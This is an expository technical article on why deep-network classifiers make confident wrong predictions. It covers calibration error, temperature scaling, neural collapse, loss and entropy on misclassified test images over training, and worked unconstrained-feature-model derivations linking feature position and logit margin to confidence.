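# Overconfident wrong predictions in deep networks: how tight within-class clustering of features makes misclassified inputs look certain

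## Features, confidence and neural collapse

A deep neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes and produces a probability for each class. Ideally, a user could judge from those probabilities when to trust the answer. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the aim as a model that can signal "I don't know", and adds that most models in practical use cannot. Many networks put a probability close to 1 on the class they predict even when the prediction is wrong. From the output alone, these confident errors look like correct answers.

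One proposed explanation for confident errors is neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal representations of images from the same class to form a tight cluster late in training. A new image whose representation falls into the wrong cluster might then be almost indistinguishable, at the network's last layer, from a typical member of the wrong class.

### From an image to a probability

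Take a photograph of a cat and a network with only three classes: cat, dog and ship. The layers of the network transform the pixels step by step into a list of numbers. The list that leaves the last hidden layer is the feature vector, $h$, which often has hundreds of entries. For each class $k$ the final linear layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ of the same length and a single number $b_k$, the bias. From these it computes a raw score, the logit:

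$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. That probability is the network's confidence. Suppose the photograph produces logits of 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. The network wrongly predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.84.

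Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Multiplying the logits can change the confidence without changing the prediction. With logits of 2, 6 and 0, the prediction is still "dog", but the confidence rises to 0.98. The overall size of the logits, or logit scale, grows with the lengths of the feature vector and the weight vectors, because the dot product grows with both. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) makes the same observation about a simpler linear classifier, where rescaling the score changes the confidence but not the predicted label, and therefore not the accuracy.

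Two more quantities describe a prediction. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when one class takes all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$ for $K$ classes, when all classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the cat photograph has an entropy of 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The true class plays no part in this calculation. It does in the loss (cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

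$$L = -\log p_y$$

For the cat photograph, the loss is $-\log 0.114 = 2.17$. If the animal had been a dog, the same output would have given a loss of only 0.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training examples.

### Calibration and its measurement

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with an example: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that the same holds at every level of confidence. A finite test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly the same level, so researchers sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted mean of the gaps:

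$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which are split into two bins by confidence. Twenty have a confidence of 0.5 or less, averaging 0.40, and nine of those are correct, so the accuracy is 0.45 and the gap is 0.05. The other 80 have an average confidence of 0.95, and 64 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.13$. The network is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and clearly overconfident in the upper one, but the two gaps do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.73) from overall confidence (0.84) would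 let them partly cancel and give 0.11.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bin edges fall. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. With ten bins, half are empty and some hold only one prediction. Pavlovic also points out that a classifier has an ECE of zero if it ignores the input and always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence.

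A low ECE does not rule out confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.99, about ten will be wrong, with the same confidence as the correct ones. ECE compares confidence with accuracy over groups of predictions, so explaining why particular mistakes look certain also requires other measurements, such as the loss and entropy on misclassified inputs alone.

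### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for poor calibration takes place after training and leaves the network's weights alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled data that the network did not train on. The cat photograph shows the effect:

| Temperature | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Confidence in "dog" | Entropy | Loss (true class: cat) |
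|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 6, 0 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.46 |

The prediction is "dog" in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy cannot change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property for every input. They also show that entropy can only rise as the temperature rises, at a rate that depends on the variance of the logits.

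Their analysis of the fitting step shows that, at the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out data equals the average entropy of the predictions there. If the network classifies all of the held-out data correctly, no best temperature exists, because the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and every prediction approaches certainty. A single misclassified example prevents the loss from continuing to fall, because that example's loss would grow without limit.

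Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error with a single number, $T$. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE, measured with 15 bins, from 16.53% to 1.26%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reduced the ECE of the same type of network from 4.6% to 0.83%. But the same $T$ applies to every input. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that lowering confidence in wrong predictions this way also slightly lowers it in correct ones.

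Temperature scaling also helps to compare networks. If one network's logits were exactly twice another's, its fitted temperature would also be twice as large, and the two networks' outputs after scaling would be identical. Recalibrated ECE, the calibration error that remains after temperature scaling, therefore excludes differences that come from logit scale alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives as a reason for using temperature scaling in comparisons that differences in overall confidence can hide other calibration trends between models.

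### Neural collapse

A network classifies a training image correctly when the correct class has the largest logit, but the loss on that image stays positive unless the class has a probability of exactly 1. As Mukhoti and colleagues explain, training can therefore keep raising the probability of the correct class even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens to the features during that extra training. They trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. For most datasets they counted the terminal phase from the point where training accuracy reached 99.9%, since a few wrong labels in the data can keep it from reaching 100%. At intervals they passed the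 training images through each network and recorded the feature vectors. They reported four connected tendencies:

- NC1: the features of each class shrink towards their class mean, the average feature vector of that class's training examples.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the average of all features, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. With $K$ classes the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees. The name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
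- NC3: the weight vector of each class lines up with the mean of that class, up to a common scale factor.
- NC4: the network's prediction comes to agree with a simple rule, which is to pick the class whose mean lies nearest to the feature vector.

The measure of NC1 compares the scatter within classes with the distances between them. Write $\mu_k$ for the mean of class $k$ and $\mu_G$ for the average over all features. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ averages $(h-\mu_k)(h-\mu_k)^\top$ over all training examples, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ averages $(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$ over the classes. Then

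$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the dagger marks the pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse rarely exists here: $K$ class means differ from each other in at most $K-1$ directions, and feature space usually has many more. The pseudo-inverse works only in the directions in which the means differ, so scatter in any other direction does not count. Papyan and colleagues interpret the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the differences between classes as the signal. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, gives the same formula.

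Suppose one class has one-dimensional training features at −1.2 and −0.8, and another has them at 0.8 and 1.2. The class means are −1 and 1, the between-class variance is 1, and the within-class variance is 0.04, so NC1 is (0.04 / 1) / 2 = 0.02. If the features move ten times closer to their class means, NC1 falls to 0.0002. If every feature doubles instead, both variances grow fourfold and NC1 stays at 0.02, but the logits (bias aside) double and confidence rises. Within-class spread, as NC1 measures it, is therefore separate from logit scale, even if a long training run changes both.

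The degree of collapse varies widely. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around $10^{-4}$ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that NC1 falls by two to three orders of magnitude in networks with six hidden layers, which were trained on a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

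### The claim about confident errors

Papyan and colleagues presented collapse as beneficial. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, though it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* that too much collapse, indicated by an excessively small NC1, makes a network overconfident even in its wrong predictions, because the features of a misclassified image lie close to the mean of the wrong class.

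This argument applies a property of training data to test data. Neural collapse is defined on the training images, nearly all of which the network classifies correctly by the time collapse occurs, but the confident errors that matter to users occur on new images. In the 2020 experiments, the ResNet for CIFAR-10 had almost no training errors left but misclassified about one test image in ten. For CIFAR-100, the test error rate was one in three. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) partly links the two kinds of data by bounding the gap between within-class variance on the training set and in the whole population. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, but it applies to an average, so a minority of images can still lie far from their class mean, and misclassified images may well be among them.

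Papyan and colleagues checked only NC4 on test images, and found that the disagreement between the network and the nearest-mean rule moved towards zero as training went on. A misclassified test image therefore usually has features nearer to the wrong class mean than to the right one, but NC4 does not determine how near. It holds both for an image whose features coincide with the wrong mean and for one whose features lie barely past the halfway point between two means, where the two logits are almost equal and the confidence is at most about one half.

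## How loss and entropy on wrong predictions change during training

During training, a network's loss on test images can rise for many epochs (passes through the training data) while its accuracy on the same images improves. Any explanation of how confident errors develop has to account for this pattern.

### Rising test loss and improving accuracy

Guo and colleagues described this pattern in their 2017 paper on calibration, using a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value, and both test error and test loss dropped immediately. The network then began to overfit the loss, so test loss climbed again even as test error fell from 29% to 27%.

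Guo and colleagues linked this to miscalibration, because a network whose training loss keeps falling after it has fitted the training images becomes more confident on average. Deeper and wider networks had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), though they did not claim that the extra capacity caused it.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), a mathematical study of training past the point where a model fits its data, reports a run with the same pattern. As the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, the loss on validation images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

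Recent work still finds this pattern. In the experiments of *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), image classifiers given ordinary supervised training reached their best validation loss and ECE early and then got worse on both, and their confidence saturated within tens of epochs. The pattern also occurs with text. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) reports on a BERT language model trained to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish. Its average validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but its macro-F1, a score that weights every class equally, peaked at epoch 15. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), language models trained repeatedly on limited text kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had begun to rise.

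A network's loss can rise without the network getting worse at telling classes apart. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the validation loss into calibration error, which an ideal adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. They estimated the refinement error as the loss after temperature scaling. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their lowest values at different epochs. The raw loss was higher at a later epoch than at its minimum, but the loss after temperature scaling was lower. Berta and colleagues add that models which see a large dataset only once are often well calibrated, but that training for many epochs, including fine-tuning, still tends to produce miscalibration.

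### Correct and incorrect predictions separately

To find out which predictions were responsible for the rising test loss, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and, at each epoch, calculated the average loss and entropy separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

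On the training images, the loss broadly fell throughout for both correctly classified and misclassified images. On the test images, the average loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped. Only the misclassified images caused this rise, because the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Entropy fell throughout training for both groups, so the network concentrated its probability on fewer classes whether or not its prediction was right. Test ECE also rose after epoch 150. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that the network gradually becomes more confident in its incorrect predictions, and they attributed this to growing weights.

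By the end, the network misclassified 4.95% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.35%. We can use these two figures to roughly estimate how confident the errors were. If the network was overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Each wrong prediction adds its whole confidence to that difference, while a correct prediction adds nothing or reduces it, since confidence cannot exceed 1. The errors must then have had an average confidence of at least 4.35/4.95, or 0.88. The ECE was not specific to a single run, since *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) repeated the 350-epoch schedule with three random seeds and obtained an average of 4.36%.

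When Mukhoti and colleagues stopped training earlier, at the epoch with the best validation expected calibration error (ECE), the test ECE improved but the test error was significantly higher.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked ECE during training in a small network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. On the training images, ECE rose, peaked and then fell as the network fitted the data. Test ECE did not reliably follow this pattern, and in some runs it rose while training ECE fell. With the Muon optimiser, training ECE fell almost to zero but test ECE stayed high.

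They explain the difference using the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. Training on cross-entropy pushes the margins of training images up until they are all positive. A misclassified test image has a negative margin by definition, and nothing in training pushes it up.

### Why loss rises as entropy falls

Loss and entropy can move in opposite directions because only the loss depends on the true class. Suppose a network gives a wrong class a confidence of $c$. All the other classes, including the true one, share the remaining $1-c$, so the true class has a probability of at most $1-c$ and

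$$L = -\ln p_y \ge -\ln(1-c)$$

The entropy for the same confidence is highest when the other $K-1$ classes share the remainder equally:

$$H \le -c\ln c-(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{K-1}$$

As $c$ approaches 1, the limit on entropy falls to zero and the minimum loss grows without bound. With ten classes the values are:

| Confidence | Loss if correct | Minimum loss if wrong | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
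| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

Networks are often much more confident than the last row shows. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. This median covers correct and incorrect predictions together, but an error at that confidence would have a loss of at least 11.5.

Raising confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss on a correct prediction by only 0.009, but raises the minimum possible loss on a wrong one by 2.3. Offsetting that increase takes about 254 such correct predictions, and a network with 95% accuracy has only 19 correct predictions per error. On the training set, almost no errors remain to offset the reduction in loss from correct predictions.

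Accuracy and average loss can rise together. Suppose a network classifies 94% of test images correctly, with an average loss of 0.05, and 6% incorrectly, with an average loss of 3.0. Its overall loss is $0.94 \times 0.05 + 0.06 \times 3.0 = 0.227$. Later it classifies 95% correctly, with an average loss of 0.02, and 5% incorrectly, with an average loss of 5.0. Its overall loss is now $0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 5.0 = 0.269$. The overall loss rises because the higher loss on wrong predictions outweighs the drop in errors and the lower loss on correct predictions.

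*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a simpler model, a linear classifier with more parameters than its training data can determine. With enough data and a suitable stopping point, the classifier's expected loss on new data approaches the best possible value. If training instead continues toward convergence, that loss grows without limit.

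An error can have a high loss even when the network's confidence is low. If a network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.499 for ship and 0.001 for cat, the loss is 6.9 but the confidence is only 0.5. The entropy is 0.70, whereas a highly confident prediction would have an entropy near zero. Confidence is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, and the same inequality holds for averages over a group. If a group of errors has an average entropy of 0.1, its average confidence must be at least 0.90. The falling entropy in the curves of Mukhoti and colleagues is therefore important evidence that the growing loss comes from growing confidence in a wrong class.

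### A changing set of errors

Those curves have a weakness, however, because the set of misclassified images can change from epoch to epoch. If training corrects the easy errors, the average changes even if the network's output for the remaining errors stays the same.

The average loss on errors can rise and their average entropy can fall, as they did in the ResNet-50 experiment, without the network becoming more confident in any mistake. Suppose a network makes six errors on a two-class problem, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.6 in three of them and 0.99 in the other three. The average loss is 2.76 and the average entropy is 0.36. If the network then corrects the three 0.6 errors and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss on the remaining errors is 4.61 and the average entropy is 0.06.

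The overall test loss always covers the same images. In the example it would fall, because the corrected images now have a lower loss and the others have not changed. For the ResNet-50 it rose, so the loss must have increased on at least some images. Correcting easy errors therefore cannot fully explain the rise in the average loss on misclassified images, although it may have exaggerated it. The overall loss does not show which images got worse. They could be images the network had already misclassified and became more confident about, or images it had previously classified correctly.

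Such reversals are common. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, compared the predictions at each epoch $e$ with those at the final epoch $E$. They define $L_e$ as the fraction of test images that the network gets wrong at epoch $e$ but right at the end, and $F_e$ as the fraction that it gets right at epoch $e$ but wrong at the end. The two fractions account for the whole change in accuracy:

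$$\mathrm{acc}(E) = \mathrm{acc}(e) + L_e - F_e$$

Accuracy can rise from 94% to 95% if the network corrects 1% of the images and makes no new errors, or if it corrects 3% and starts to misclassify another 2%. In the second case, two fifths of the final errors are new. Stern and colleagues found forgotten images, which a network classifies correctly at some point in training but misclassifies later, in every setting they tested. These settings covered several types of network on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and included cases where test accuracy kept improving. Many of the images misclassified at the end had been classified correctly for much of training. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) had earlier described images that an ImageNet network classified correctly before a cut in the learning rate but incorrectly afterwards. The test loss of the ResNet-50 also began to rise at a cut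 in the learning rate.

Counting confident errors avoids part of the problem, because correcting easy errors can reduce an average's denominator but cannot add to a count. *Certainty-Validity* (2026) gives such counts for a model that sorted about 20,000 film reviews into positive and negative, with 0.7 as the threshold for a confident prediction:

| Epoch | Test accuracy | All errors | Confident errors | Confident share of errors |
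|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 3,589 | 1,507 | 42% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 3,470 | 2,029 | 58% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 2,601 | 1,932 | 74% |
| 9 | 86.3% | 2,748 | 2,275 | 83% |

At epoch 9 the model made 841 fewer errors than at epoch 1 but 768 more confident errors, so at least 768 reviews must have become confident errors in that time. The paper interprets this as uncertain errors turning into confident ones, but the counts would be the same if some of the new confident errors had started as correct predictions. The experiment is also unusual because the architecture selects among discrete internal paths, and test accuracy temporarily collapsed to 68% at epoch 3 and 63% at epoch 7.

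At epoch 9, the model was still less confident in its errors than in its correct predictions. Its confidence was below the 0.7 threshold on 17% of errors, compared with fewer than 3% of correct predictions. Low confidence was still some sign of an error, but it identified a much smaller share of errors than at epoch 1, when 58% were below the threshold.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) uses AUROC to measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Late in training, it fell while test accuracy continued to rise. This result is also hard to interpret because the set of errors changes. When a network corrects its least confident mistakes, the remaining errors are harder to separate from correct predictions.

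### Following the same images

A direct test would track every test image that the network misclassifies at, say, epoch 150, and record its predicted class, confidence, entropy and loss until training ends. If average confidence in the original wrong classes rose across this whole group, the network would be growing more certain of the same mistakes. If it stayed level or fell, the rise in the usual curves would have to come from the network correcting easy errors and making new ones. Images that were classified correctly at epoch 150 but incorrectly at the end would show how confident the new errors are.

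The first group must keep the images that the network later classifies correctly. Averaging over only the images that are still wrong at the end would bias the result towards growing confidence, because it would leave out those on which the wrong class lost enough probability for the prediction to change.

Existing studies cover parts of this test. Stern and colleagues follow individual images but record only whether each prediction is right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) follows test images across saved versions of a network and finds that correctly classified ones settle on their final label quickly, but it does not track confidence either.

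The closest match comes from language models. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) plots the average log-probability of each sample, a measure of confidence, at every epoch of fine-tuning. For a large share of samples, confidence rose from epoch to epoch, and the quality of their output often fell. Because the plot follows individual samples, the rise does not come from a change in which samples are counted. But quality is a score for generated text, and that text can change between epochs, so rising confidence does not necessarily mean more confidence in the same mistake.

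*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares the OpenCoder model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Average confidence on programs that failed their tests rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and average entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.24. However, the failing programs before and after tuning are different, so the comparison has the same weakness as the ResNet-50 curves.

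## How a position near the wrong class mean produces certainty

The final layer of a classifier computes its probabilities only from the feature vector. If a photograph of a cat had the same features as an average dog, it would receive the same probabilities, including the high confidence. The clustering explanation requires only that the cat's features lie near the mean for dogs. The classifier's confidence that the cat is a dog then depends on how close the features are to that mean and how large the logits have become.

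### From distance to confidence

Take a test image whose feature vector $h$ lies near the mean $\mu_j$ of a wrong class $j$. Softmax depends only on differences between logits. Because the final layer is linear, moving from the class mean to the test image changes the lead of class $j$ over another class $k$ by

$$[z_j(h)-z_k(h)]-[z_j(\mu_j)-z_k(\mu_j)]=(w_j-w_k)\cdot(h-\mu_j)$$

Between the mean of class $j$ and the test image's features $h$, the gap between the logits of classes $j$ and $k$ changes by at most the length of $w_j-w_k$ times the distance from $h$ to the mean, since the biases cancel. As that distance shrinks, the test image's probabilities approach those at the mean, where the training examples of class $j$ sit once their features have collapsed.

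Suppose that the class means, centred on zero, and the weight vectors have settled into the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse (NC2 and NC3). Let $D$ be the distance between any two class means, and let $m$ be the logit margin at a class mean, meaning that class's lead over each of the others. A feature vector at a distance $\varepsilon D$ from the mean of class $j$ then gives class $j$ a lead of at least $(1-2\varepsilon)m$. At a tenth of the distance between means, class $j$ keeps at least 80% of this margin. At half the distance, the lower bound is zero, because the feature vector may lie midway between two means.

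The worst case is a feature vector that has moved straight towards another class mean. Moving away from the other means raises confidence, and moving at right angles to all the differences between weight vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged, so distance alone is an imperfect guide to confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.39 between confidence and distance to the class mean, in a network that had fitted its training data almost perfectly. The distance used was a simple one that treats each feature separately, and the paper leaves open whether a better one would track confidence more closely.

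### The margin in the free-feature model

The size of $m$ determines how certain a prediction at a class mean is. Cross-entropy alone does not limit $m$, because the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to all classes equally, are common additions to training that do limit it.

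The free-feature model, which the literature calls the unconstrained feature model, gives the resulting margin exactly. It removes every layer except the last and lets training adjust the feature vector of each training image directly, as if it were a weight. The justification is that a large enough network can send its training images almost anywhere in feature space. With $N$ training images, training minimises

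$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|w_k\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_i\|^2$$

plus a similar penalty on the biases. The constants $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ set the strength of the penalties. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that penalising weights, features and biases together makes the problem well posed. Without penalties or label smoothing, the best margin would be infinite.

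At the best solution to this objective, the features of each class collapse to their mean. If the features of one class differ, replacing them all with their average cannot raise the average loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the features when the weights are fixed. The replacement also lowers the penalty on the features. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, prove that the solution also has zero biases and the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse when the classes are equally large and the feature vectors have at least as many entries as there are classes.

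Only the margin $m$ remains to be found. Each training image gives its true class the probability

$$p=\frac{e^m}{e^m+K-1}$$

If label smoothing moves a share $\delta$ of the target probability, the average loss is

$$\ln(e^m+K-1)-\left(1-\delta\,\frac{K-1}{K}\right)m$$

The penalty also depends on $m$. If all weight vectors have length $w$ and all feature vectors have length $r$, the symmetric arrangement gives $m=wr\,K/(K-1)$. The penalty is $\tfrac12(\lambda_W K w^2+\lambda_H N r^2)$. For a fixed product $wr$ it is smallest when its two terms are equal, and it then comes to

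$$\sqrt{KN\lambda_W\lambda_H}\;\frac{K-1}{K}\,m$$

At the best margin, the derivative of loss plus penalty is zero:

$$p-1+\frac{K-1}{K}\,s=0,\qquad s=\delta+\sqrt{KN\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

Solving for the confidence and the margin gives

$$p=1-\frac{s(K-1)}{K},\qquad m=\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{s}-K+1\right)$$

The number $s$ combines smoothing and regularisation, which both reduce confidence in the same way. The formulas hold for $s$ below 1. At higher values, the penalties are strong enough to make all logits zero, so each class gets a probability of $1/K$.

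Guo and colleagues give the same formula for $s$ in their 2024 paper on label smoothing, but the weight and feature matrices in their main theorem multiply to logits that are $K$ times too large. For ten classes and $s=0.01$, the margin would be 69 instead of 6.9. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the correct logits, as does Hong and Ling's theorem for training without label smoothing.

A value of 0.01 for $s$ is realistic. Hong and Ling trained networks with $\lambda_W=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda_H=10^{-6}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, those penalties give $s=0.022$ without label smoothing, and a confidence of 0.98 at each class mean. Reducing $s$ tenfold adds only about 2.3 to the margin.

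### From the true class mean to the wrong one

With ten classes and $s=0.01$, the margin is $\ln 991=6.90$ and the confidence at a class mean is 0.991. Now place the features of a misclassified test image on the straight line from the mean of its true class to the mean of a wrong class, a fraction $t$ of the way along. The logits change linearly along this line. Measured from the eight remaining classes, which stay level with each other, the wrong class has a logit of $tm$ and the true class has a logit of $(1-t)m$. The confidence in the wrong class is

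$$\frac{e^{tm}}{e^{tm}+e^{(1-t)m}+K-2}$$

| Fraction $t$ | Confidence in the wrong class | Probability of the true class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 4.19 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.07 |

The two classes are equally probable at the halfway point. Beyond it, the wrong class is more probable than the true class by a factor of $e^{(2t-1)m}$, which is 4 at $t=0.6$, 63 at $t=0.8$ and 991 at the wrong class mean. Because this factor grows exponentially, features can produce a confident error without reaching the wrong class mean. Confidence passes 0.9 a little over seven tenths of the way there.

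As $t$ increases from 0.6 to 1, loss rises and entropy falls. Average loss and entropy changed in the same way for misclassified test images in Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment. Training would produce this pattern, even at a constant logit scale, if it moved the features of misclassified images towards wrong class means. The model cannot show that training does this, because it specifies the features of the training images, while $t$, which describes a new image, is assumed.

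### Position and scale

Larger logits can produce the same rise in confidence without any movement between the class means. Multiplying every weight vector by the same number multiplies $m$ by that number and leaves each feature vector where it was, so neither $t$ nor the within-class spread changes. The following table gives the confidence in the wrong class for three margins:

| Fraction $t$ | $m=3.45$ | $m=6.90$ | $m=13.80$ |
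|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.9996 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |

Halving the margin lowers the confidence of a feature vector exactly at the wrong class mean to 0.78, so tight clustering around that mean does not guarantee near-certainty. Doubling the margin raises the confidence of a feature vector at $t=0.6$ from 0.73 to 0.94, almost the value at $t=0.8$ with the original margin. An increase in confidence on errors could therefore come from features lying closer to the wrong mean, from a larger margin, or from both.

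The full set of probabilities still distinguishes a smaller margin from a position farther from the wrong class mean. A feature vector at $t=1$ with half the margin has a confidence of 0.78 and an entropy of 1.02, close to the 0.73 and 0.96 of one at $t=0.6$ with the full margin. But their losses are 3.70 and 1.70. The losses differ because the true class is clearly the second most probable class at $t=0.6$, while at the wrong class mean it gets no more probability than any other losing class, whatever the margin. In the model, the true class's logit divided by the predicted class's logit, both measured relative to the remaining classes, equals $(1-t)/t$. The margin cancels out, so this ratio depends only on position.

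Temperature scaling changes only the scale of the logits, so it leaves the feature vector near the wrong class mean. For example, a temperature of 2 changes the values in the middle column of the table to those in the left one.

### Where trained networks differ from the model

The first assumption is that training can place features freely. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed note that practical networks typically stop short of exact collapse, because the deep layers cannot rearrange features arbitrarily when the earlier layers leave them far from collapsed. They study a model that keeps features near given starting positions, and prove that optimisation then reduces the spread within classes. If some spread remains, confidence varies between training images instead of taking a single value. The assumption is weakest on hard datasets such as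 the reduced ImageNet, where features scatter so widely that a class mean no longer represents a typical training example.

Critics have also objected that free features follow different training dynamics from those of a whole network, and may have a different best solution. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) answers the second objection for deep residual networks and transformers. It proves that their best solutions approach those of a free-feature model as the number of blocks grows. The paper's version of the free-feature model fixes the length of the feature vectors, so the weights alone set the logit scale.

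For networks with two linear layers per block, the proof requires a weight penalty that weakens with depth. Súkeník and colleagues describe a dataset on which such networks cannot reach collapse if the penalty stays constant. The theorem concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find, though in their experiments collapse became stronger with depth in networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained for 5,000 epochs.

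Unlike the model's penalties, ordinary weight decay acts on the weights of all layers and limits feature length only indirectly. When Hong and Ling compared trained networks with the model, they added an explicit penalty on the features. The average logits of a VGG13 network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal classes were within about 4% of the model's solution. The difference was about 10% for a VGG11 network and more unequal classes. The model therefore predicts logits fairly well when training matches its assumptions, but these figures do not cover networks trained without the extra penalty.

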